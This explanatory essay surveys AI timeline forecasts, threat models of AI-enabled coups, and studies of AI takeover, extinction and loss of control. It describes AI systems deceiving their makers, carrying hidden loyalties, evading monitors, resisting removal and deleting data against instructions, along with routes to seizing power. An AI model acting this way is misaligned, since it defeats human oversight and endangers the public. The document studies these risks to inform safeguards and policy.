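*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will first build a "superhuman coder". To qualify, the AI must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human engineers, using only 5% of its computing power.

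Their simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates AI's **time horizon**, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times longer than 15 minutes, so reaching it would take about 16.3 doublings.

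The date then depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. The table shows this calculation for Lifland's central estimates but leaves out the rest of the simulation, which also accounts for cost, unreleased models and AI's help with research.

| Assumption about the trend | Lifland's probability | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 3.1 years | Spring 2028 |
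| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45% | 6.1 years | Spring 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 14 years | Early 2039 |

The required horizon matters almost as much. Jurkovic thought a horizon of one and a half months would be enough, which takes only ten doublings. The trend would reach that by the end of 2028 even with no acceleration.

Their other method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best people on these tasks, then added the time it would need to master what real work requires beyond them, such as handling huge codebases or working without automatic feedback.

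After considering influences outside the models, Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. The story has the superhuman coder arrive in March 2027 because the team regarded 2027 as the most likely year. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less can call it the most likely year and still think the coder probably won't arrive then. Many readers missed this distinction, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario explaining it.

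### From coding to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and asks what would follow. It estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone without AI or extra computing power. It then divides that time by the research multiplier, which rises along the way.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date | 80% range |
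|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | March 2027 (assumed) | |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 | | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

Nineteen years of human research takes about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. This is how more than a century of work fits into about a year. But the inputs are extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for how long humans alone would need for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. A story needs a specific date, and in this one superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before their median estimate.

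### The curve and its critics

In 2025 the writer titotal examined the equations and code behind the coding forecast, and objected that the team had little evidence for the accelerating curve, which was a major reason for the early dates. If the length of task AI can complete first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. AI could then complete tasks of any length by December 2028.

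The accelerating curve also makes present ability nearly irrelevant to the forecast. If the best AI in March 2025 could manage only 15-second tasks, a sixtieth of the measured figure, AI would reach Lifland's ten-year horizon more than two years later on the steady trend, but less than four months later on the accelerating one. The accelerating forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

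Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration partly because METR's doubling time had fallen from about seven months over 2019–2025 to 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though this was based on few data points. They also thought that someone who can manage a one-month project has already learnt most of what a two-month project requires. These are reasonable grounds for considering an accelerating curve, but they don't establish the 10% figure.

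The team accepted several of titotal's points. It agreed that a graph it had publicised didn't show a typical run of the model, dropped one of its arguments for acceleration, and said it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. It defended guessing the highest possible RE-Bench score, arguing that fitting a curve with a guess was better than not fitting one. The team also found a bug in its code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before full automation and so made the median about nine months too early. Lifland and Jurkovic's page now carries a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

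Other critics doubted the list of gaps. FutureSearch argued in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor, and that a team of AI agents would still have to work out how to divide the work and combine the results. *Comments on AI 2027* adds that forecasters tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply published there accepted the warning as fair, but said that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project responded to the wider complaint that it merely extends straight lines by saying that they are a good place to start.

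The criticism weakens the date more than the general idea. Lifland's own 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, which is hardly overconfident. The false precision comes mainly from turning that wide range into a story in which each event happens in a named month.

### What has happened since

The team replaced its model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. It forecasts an "Automated Coder", a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

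In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The estimate of how much AI speeds up coding was poor, partly because the AI Futures Project had overestimated the speed-up at the start. The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the real lead among top American companies was two months at most.

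That error affects the plot, because one committee can halt the most dangerous system only if no other company is about to build something similar. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a different story, in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain.

By April 2026 the forecasts were getting earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported that Lifland's median had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

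In its latest update, on 16 August 2026, AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The team also raised its estimate of the real pace of progress to 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. All these forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

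The August model added two ways of estimating the date, from company revenue and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In his simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

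The starting uplift is hard to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and one of 4 gives autumn 2027.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly raises the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That support is only partly independent, because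 Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt has also worked with the AI Futures Project.

A good score so far is also weak evidence about takeover. The team based its account of 2025 and 2026 mainly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. From 2027 onwards, the story depends on how AI systems form goals, whether researchers notice, and what frightened officials do. Progress at 75% of the predicted speed doesn't show how likely a real Agent-4 would be to deceive its makers. The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate so far. It predicted that China would have begun merging its leading AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but the team found no sign of this.

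### The price of detail

The table below shows how quickly added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. It uses invented probabilities for a simplified version of the race ending.

| Event | Chance, given the events above | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research by 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| The resulting system has harmful goals of its own | 40% | 20% |
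| Researchers catch it deceiving them | 50% | 10% |
| The company keeps using it anyway | 50% | 5% |
| China has already stolen an earlier model | 50% | 2.5% |
| The vote to continue was exactly 6–4 | 20% | 0.5% |

The complete story has a 1 in 200 chance, even though each step has at least a 1 in 5 chance. But takeover doesn't need all these events. If it follows whenever the company keeps using a system it has caught, whether or not China stole anything, that alone gives a 5% chance of takeover. There is also a 10% chance that the system has harmful goals and nobody catches it, which the team considers very plausible. If takeover follows in 80% of those cases, that adds 8 percentage points. The total is 13%, 26 times the probability of the complete story.

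One wrong detail therefore doesn't justify dismissing the danger. The effect of a wrong detail depends on its role in the plot. An 8–2 vote to continue would have led to the same outcome. But if China had never stolen the model, the White House might have felt less pressure to race, and the committee might have voted to stop.

Detail has uses that don't depend on the story coming true. It lets people compare a forecast with events. Progress could be graded at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, but a general warning about rapid AI progress would have given no pace to measure against. Writers who have to say what happens next also face questions that an abstract argument can skip, such as who would have the authority to switch off Agent-4. Working on the project led Alexander to think that hacking would make people afraid of AI before biological weapons did. Critics can also point to the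 month where they think *AI 2027* goes wrong and write a different continuation, as the team did when the race between companies proved closer than it had expected.

### A story about what should happen

Many readers took the slowdown ending as advice, although the team had said it wasn't. On 9 July 2026 the team published its actual recommendation, "AI 2040: Plan A", also as a scenario. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI and verify that both are complying. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent cautiously solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. In September Kokotajlo testified about AI to a US Senate subcommittee.

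The interview summary ranks five dangers that the plan is meant to address. Loss of control is the most worrying, followed by concentration of power, a world war, mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists. The concern about power is that one to three companies could take over most jobs, choose the AI's values in secret and eventually command armies of robots. The slowdown ending made that problem worse by merging the American companies. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and safely, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

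Plan A depends on a step that failed in the earlier story. In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats consider a pause in December 2027. Their engineers believe that they could monitor each other's chips, but the governments don't trust each other and reach no agreement. Plan A is still consistent with that story, because a recommendation can be worth following even if governments will probably ignore it. But a plan with five necessary steps, each with a 70% chance of success, has only a 17% chance of working as written. Much of such a plan's value therefore depends on what happens when a step fails, which is a good reason for Plan A's emphasis on keeping the whole process reversible.

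## How do analysts work out whether a small group could seize power?

Analysts build threat models to investigate how easily small groups in general could seize power. A scenario like *AI 2027* can't show this, because it follows one set of people making one set of decisions, even though one branch ends with a committee that could keep power for good. To build a threat model, analysts ask what stops a small group from seizing power today, whether advanced AI would remove that obstacle, and who could then take advantage. Past coups help them identify the obstacle, but to answer the other two questions they have to reason about technology that doesn't exist yet.

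The most detailed threat model of this kind is *AI-enabled coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought published in April 2025. They consider AI that outperforms top experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Their argument doesn't require that anyone has solved alignment, or that one company leads the field, though they think a coup would be significantly more likely if one did.

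### Why plotters need other people

Every ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can obstruct a plot by refusing orders, delaying them or telling a journalist. Other kinds of large projects have also needed many workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak.

Some successful coups have involved very few soldiers. 80,000 Hours cites research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, who found that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

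Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* explains how this can happen. Davidson summarises it in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers rarely want to fight one another, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement looks true, and soldiers who dislike the coup go along with it because they think everyone else has. Some plotters gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

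A coup needs active help from a few people and inaction from many more. Afterwards, the new rulers still have to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread.

### How AI could replace them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that could free a plotter from this dependence. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the person in charge. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want this, even without planning a coup. For example, a government under threat of war might rush to replace soldiers with robots and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. That omission would matter only if the head of state gave an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that the text of current American law might not rule out robots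 that simply obey the president, although he thinks such an army would violate the intention of the Constitution.

The robots wouldn't have to make up the whole army. Davidson suggests that, by Singh's logic, a plotter with control of 10% of a country's military AI might succeed if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Another development is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but covertly serves one person. By April 2025 researchers had trained AI systems to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. *AI-enabled coups* argues that it could become harder to catch, because the leading company's AI might be much more capable than anything its auditors had, and because few people might be watching once AI did most of the work of building new AI. 80,000 Hours gives reasons for optimism as well, since thorough testing might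 expose a hidden loyalty and the training data might contain traces of it. Nobody yet knows whether hiding a loyalty or detecting one will be easier.

The remaining development is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, making them equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes the AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain. If everyone had access to such a workforce, rivals could hold one another in check. But rising costs, automated research or a government merger could leave only one or two leading projects. Within a project, executives could keep the best systems to themselves once AI had replaced most of the researchers.

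In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and may never release some of them. They warn that a company could gain enough power this way to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly, before anyone outside the company noticed.

Each of these developments makes the others more dangerous. A president with exclusive access to an expert AI could ask it how to get loyal robots into the army, and a company with the best AI could give its systems a secret loyalty that nobody else could detect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar combine these developments into five routes to a coup and propose a safeguard for each.

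| Route | How it would work | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Military robots obey one leader even when the orders are illegal | Split command, or require several officials to approve major orders |
| Hidden loyalty | Military AI secretly serves someone outside the chain of command | Use AI from several independent developers |
| Hacking | A group with far better AI disables or takes over many military systems at once | Use the best AI to protect critical systems before releasing it widely |
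| Secret build-up | AI and robots design and make weapons without human workers who could raise the alarm | Oversee weapons research and any factory that could quickly switch to weapons |
| Conventional coup or gradual removal of checks | AI helps with strategy, propaganda and surveillance | Ban partisan use of government AI, and share strategic AI widely |

Only the first three routes require the army to have adopted autonomous weapons already.

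### Who would be in a position to do it?

The most likely plotters are heads of state, leaders of AI companies and senior military officers. A head of state starts with legal authority and can work openly, presenting each step as legitimate. Political scientists call the end of this process an executive coup. Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, although it is hard to say exactly when it changed.

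A company executive who wanted to seize power would have the AI but no army, and would have to keep the plan secret. If someone had stored a copy of the model, a new testing method could expose its hidden loyalty five years later. Davidson also expects a real automated army to consist of hundreds of specialised AI systems running different equipment. He told AXRP that it might turn out to be impossible for a company to keep covert control of them all while military contractors checked the designs.

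Military officers might use AI in a more traditional kind of coup. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack into it and make it tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The adviser serves the same purpose as the captured radio station in Singh's account, but each officer gets the false news privately, from a source he already trusts.

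Davidson considers the risk especially high in autocracies such as China and Russia, where the leader has already completed much of the process and could use AI to make the result permanent. He thinks an executive coup would be easiest in these countries, but the safeguards in the table were designed for democracies and would help least there.

### Are past coups a good guide?

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them took place in mature democracies, and a count of successes doesn't give the probability of success. 80,000 Hours itself also describes the small-force cases as extreme examples. In another of these cases, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, but French troops put him back in office within days.

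There is less precedent for a coup by a company. Davidson's main example is the American fruit company that helped arrange a coup in a much poorer country. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its weapons to overthrow the government it supplies. He thinks this is because weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and because several competing manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, that company would not need other manufacturers to join it. The nearest recent case is from 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched towards Moscow, then turned back.

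History therefore supports one half of the argument, that plotters have been held back by needing other people. It can't show what would happen if plotters didn't need anyone else, because they always have. The more AI differs from earlier technology, the more reason there is to worry, but the less we can learn from past coups. Davidson and his co-authors call the risk "alarmingly high" but don't give a probability. Their method couldn't produce one, because it shows how a coup could work if AI became capable enough and institutions adopted it carelessly, without estimating how likely those conditions are.

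### Making a coup harder

Many of the recommendations in *AI-enabled coups* are rules for AI companies. Companies should train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a hidden loyalty. They should also keep records of how staff use the most powerful systems, and let independent auditors examine each model's training data and inner workings. These controls need to apply to chief executives too. One inexpensive measure is to store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that anyone can check whether somebody has altered the model.

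For military AI, the three researchers tentatively suggest that a country's autonomous weapons should never fire on its own citizens at home. They also propose a remote off-switch, controlled by people, that works whether or not the AI cooperates.

Rules for AI are hard to write for a constitutional crisis, such as a president and a court disagreeing about whether an order is legal. If AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, those people become enormously powerful. If it always defers to the court, the judges could stage a coup. If it interprets the law on its own, someone may find a loophole. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't claim to have solved this, but they recommend testing AI on a huge number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on it.

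Sharing AI more widely reduces the risk of a coup but can create other dangers. If everyone had AI that was expert at designing weapons, terrorists would have it too, but a person with sole access might use it to seize power. As a compromise, the researchers suggest giving dangerous systems to several groups that can watch one another, such as auditors, government agencies and legislators from all the major parties. Most other AI could be public.

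A determined leader might remove the safeguards. The three researchers reply that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a government and an AI company, can't be removed without another party's consent. They also think many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. That is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it, and it is least reassuring when a leader already controls the courts and the legislature.

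### Gaining power without a coup

The 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration adds two ways a few people could gain power without seizing a government. Hadshar also wrote the profile, so its agreement with *AI-enabled coups* isn't independent support.

One is economic. About half of the world's output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to whoever owned the AI. Governments might then collect most of their revenue from a few AI companies and have less financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive. Davidson and his co-authors compare this with oil-rich states, whose governments are often less responsive to citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was already an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The growth models discussed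 later address whether a company could go on to outgrow the rest of the world.

The other is weakened public understanding. Companies may keep their most capable systems secret, and events may move too fast for people to follow without good AI of their own. AI advisers might also favour the companies that built them, by design or by accident. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied of its three routes and doubts that it would be enough by itself. But the routes could reinforce one another. A company could use its wealth to buy political influence, then use both to stop voters from noticing how powerful it had become. The experts the organisation consulted disagreed about which route matters most.

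Some analysts check for missing routes by listing the sources of power, which the sociologist Michael Mann divided into ideological, economic, military and political. For each one, an analyst can ask whose cooperation it depends on and whether AI could replace those people. Armies depend on soldiers, businesses on workers, states on officials, and belief systems on people who can persuade others. *AI-enabled coups* deals mainly with military and political power, while the wider profile adds more about economic and ideological power. Separating the sources also helps analysts avoid assuming that one kind of power automatically brings the rest. A company might earn a third of a country's income and still be unable to resist a single battalion. Even a complete list of routes doesn't show which ones people are likely to take.

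### When smaller harms combine

Power could also become concentrated without anyone planning it. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause several moderate harms that add up to a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents don't have unlimited ambitions. These assumptions rule out the usual starting points for takeover and coup scenarios.

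He argues that AI causes several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and that these harms interact, so the total is much worse than the sum of what each would have caused alone. In his view, the total is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

Most of the weight falls on the interaction, which Bales explains by describing how one harm can leave society less able to deal with the next:

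- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Wealthy people can protect themselves from the damage, so those with the most influence have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

A weakened society might then fail to break up a monopoly or stop an autocrat from automating the army. Extreme power concentration is one of three possible outcomes Bales describes. In the other two, people gradually hand most decisions to AI, or AI systems carry out a takeover that would have failed against a healthier society.

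Bales compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who examine how a mission could fail without claiming that it will. He deliberately concentrates on harm and leaves aside the chance that AI will strengthen cyber defences or that early accidents will lead to better regulation. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to study. But because it leaves out these possibilities, his argument can't show whether AI will leave society weaker or stronger overall.

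### Evidence from systems already in use

Governments already use AI for surveillance and policing, which provides some direct evidence. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems in countries ranging from liberal democracies to closed autocracies. They divided the life of each system into ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, and looked at each stage for features that could support authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight or the targeting of minorities.

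| System | Country | Purpose | Example of a feature they identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading licence plates | Police gave vague reasons for searches, so audits revealed little |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers had wide discretion over when to use them |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
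| Lavender | Israel | Identifying targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| IJOP | China | Policing in Xinjiang | It combined medical, location and phone data on Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Russia | Face-scan payment on the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain protesters |

The researchers had expected these features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern by type of government. The systems didn't need to be very advanced. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collected the data, but simple rules determined whom the authorities detained. People can also abuse power when no central body is in charge. Flock Safety's cameras belong to many separate businesses, neighbourhoods and police forces, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible.

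These findings add evidence from existing systems to the coup argument, which depends entirely on future AI. They show that officials do repurpose systems, as when a metro payment system became a way to find protesters, and that human checks can become a formality. But the sample is small, and Sania and colleagues chose systems that were already in use for surveillance, policing or similar purposes. They also looked only for features that support authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work. Those restraints may explain why Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck after audits found bias, while the Moscow system kept expanding. So the study can't show that democracies and autocracies face similar risks, and it doesn't measure the chance that any of these systems will help someone seize power.

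Hadshar gave feedback on this study and on Bales's paper, so neither is fully independent of the work on coups.

### Could a plotter trust the AI?

Davidson accepts that a plotter who distrusts the AI has a reason to hold back, since the AI might seize the country for itself. But if the AI only seemed obedient, the coup might still succeed before the AI took over from the plotter.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life. He asked whether she would really risk a coup if she thought there was a 5% chance that her AI had hidden goals of its own. Davidson replied that a company willing to release that AI to the public would already have accepted the 5% risk, and that training the AI to be loyal to her wouldn't obviously increase it. Filan answered that a coup would require her to give the AI much more power, especially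 over the military, than she otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point that he hadn't considered, and agreed that worry about misalignment would make companies hesitate. He still expects many of them to put AI everywhere.

He also expects that people will be able to train AI to hide a loyalty before AI can hide goals of its own. A company could devote huge research effort to teaching a system to pass particular tests, whereas a system with its own goals would have to work out how to pass them by itself. If he is right, plotters could have good reason to trust their AI for a period. If he is wrong, a coup could make a later AI takeover easier. Bales notes that concentrated power is easier to capture, and cites a historian's explanation of why the Spanish conquered the centralised societies of South America more easily than the dispersed ones further north.

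### Could institutions adapt?

Voters, courts, journalists and rival companies would all lose power in a coup, so they have strong reasons to resist one, and armies already guard against spies and sabotage. 80,000 Hours adds that competition might keep powerful AI widely available, and that AI research might not speed up enough to give one company a decisive lead. Existing laws may also apply to AI that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover such use.

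The usual reply is that institutions may not have enough time. Legislatures take years to pass laws, and they can't respond to systems they don't know about, so the speed of AI progress is one of the main points of disagreement. If AI took twenty years to go from matching experts to far exceeding them, governments could learn from several failed attempts to misuse it, whereas if it took one year, the first serious attempt might succeed.

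Trying to prevent a coup can help someone else stage one. Stronger government control over AI companies makes a corporate coup harder, but it gives officials more access to the systems they would need to stage their own. Detailed threat models might give ideas to people who want power, or persuade rivals to act first. For that reason, 80,000 Hours prefers work that is difficult to misuse, such as methods for auditing AI, to more detailed accounts of how a coup could succeed.

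## How do analysts test whether AI could take control or cause extinction?

Nobody knows the limits of an AI system far more capable than today's, whereas historians can study the limits of human plotters. Analysts can still assume that such a system will try to take control or kill everyone, and ask what would stop it. They use this kind of feasibility test to find out which methods could not work and what an AI would need to use the others, not to estimate how likely an attempt is.

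### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

A well-known test of whether AI could cause extinction is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would disprove it. They preferred this approach to estimating a probability of extinction, which they doubted would help policymakers.

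The team tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, since a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would not count, because more than 800,000 would survive.

The team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world. They also concluded that ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But they couldn't rule out extinction from an engineered pandemic, or from an effort to heat the planet far beyond ordinary warming. Both would be immensely hard to carry out and couldn't happen by accident.

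The team concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that could do all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The list of conditions is more useful than the verdict because people can check an AI against it. For example, an AI that still depends on human engineers to repair power stations doesn't meet the last condition. The verdict covers only three dangers, and a very capable AI might find another or combine several.

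Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. That is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, which a feasibility study can't settle. He recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the planet most and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help even if AI never became a threat.

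### Would takeover come first?

A month later, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection was that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone they want to rule. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population. It argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

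The bombing of Rotterdam shows that a conqueror may need to kill very few people, but the German army had already invaded the Netherlands. Britain had not been invaded, and it didn't surrender even though bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians over the following year. An AI would need some equivalent of an invading army. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them. One reader complained that the reply had changed the subject from extinction to takeover and still offered no concrete strategy. The Observatory accepts that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

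RAND's team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, whereas the Observatory asked whether an AI could reach a position where people could no longer stop it. Because these questions differ, both could be right about how hard the task they studied would be for an AI.

Takeover would make several of RAND's four requirements easier to meet. An AI that had taken over society would already control the physical systems, would have less need to hide, and could keep human workers until it had machines to replace them. It would still need a reason to kill everyone. The reply therefore gives good reason to think that extinction could be easier than RAND's analysis implies, but it doesn't show that extinction would follow a takeover. Permanently losing control of their future would be a catastrophe for people even if they all survived.

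The disagreement is also narrower than the titles suggest. The Observatory found RAND's full report more nuanced than Vermeer's short commentary. For instance, the report considers it a serious risk that AI could deceive people with authority over nuclear weapons, although it doesn't expect the resulting war to kill everyone.

### Degrees of loss of control

Most failures of control would fall far short of extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research tried to sort them by degree. They reviewed 130 works on future AI and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control from policy documents. Only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the cost of the outcome.

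| Degree | Meaning | Example | Number of the 12 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | AI locks staff out of critical systems, slowing hospitals and ports, and resists removal | 8 |
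| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent harm | Human extinction | 4 |

The boundary between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion of damage. The team took this figure from a 2011 US government threshold for counting a cyberattack as a national-level event and adjusted it for inflation.

The researchers wanted to compare scenarios by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. Few scenarios gave any detail about persistence, so the researchers used a single estimate of economic cost for both. Their graph therefore can't distinguish a terrible event that ends within a day from a slower, equally costly one that nobody can stop.

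Economic loss is a particularly poor measure of takeover. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose control during an economic boom. An AI that ruled over prosperous people might cause no measurable economic loss. The Apollo team left human disempowerment out of its study because it was too uncertain, so the study's degrees of loss of control are more useful for planning emergency responses than for describing who holds power.

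Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", though they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. In this state, AI systems have, or could get, enough ability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. They conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

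That conclusion depends on whether the danger persists. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a century. If better safeguards halve the yearly chance every decade, the total is about 18%. The team advises companies to limit where they use AI, what tools it has and what it may do without permission, which would help to lower the yearly chance. For example, an AI that schedules hospital appointments doesn't need access to the equipment that delivers drugs.

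### When every part works

Analysts can also trace how control might fail. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each danger as a hazard that leads to an event and then a consequence. In a sudden loss of control, for example, a model that can evade its monitors (the hazard) might escape (the event) and damage a power grid (the consequence). Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk. It may have no single identifiable event, and a simple chain poorly describes harm that builds up through feedback between many people and machines.

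Chin recommends **System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA), a method from safety engineering, for such cases. Older methods mostly look for the part that broke. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, emphasises that accidents can happen when no part has failed. NASA's investigators concluded that the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines. The legs had unfolded properly and the software had run as programmed.

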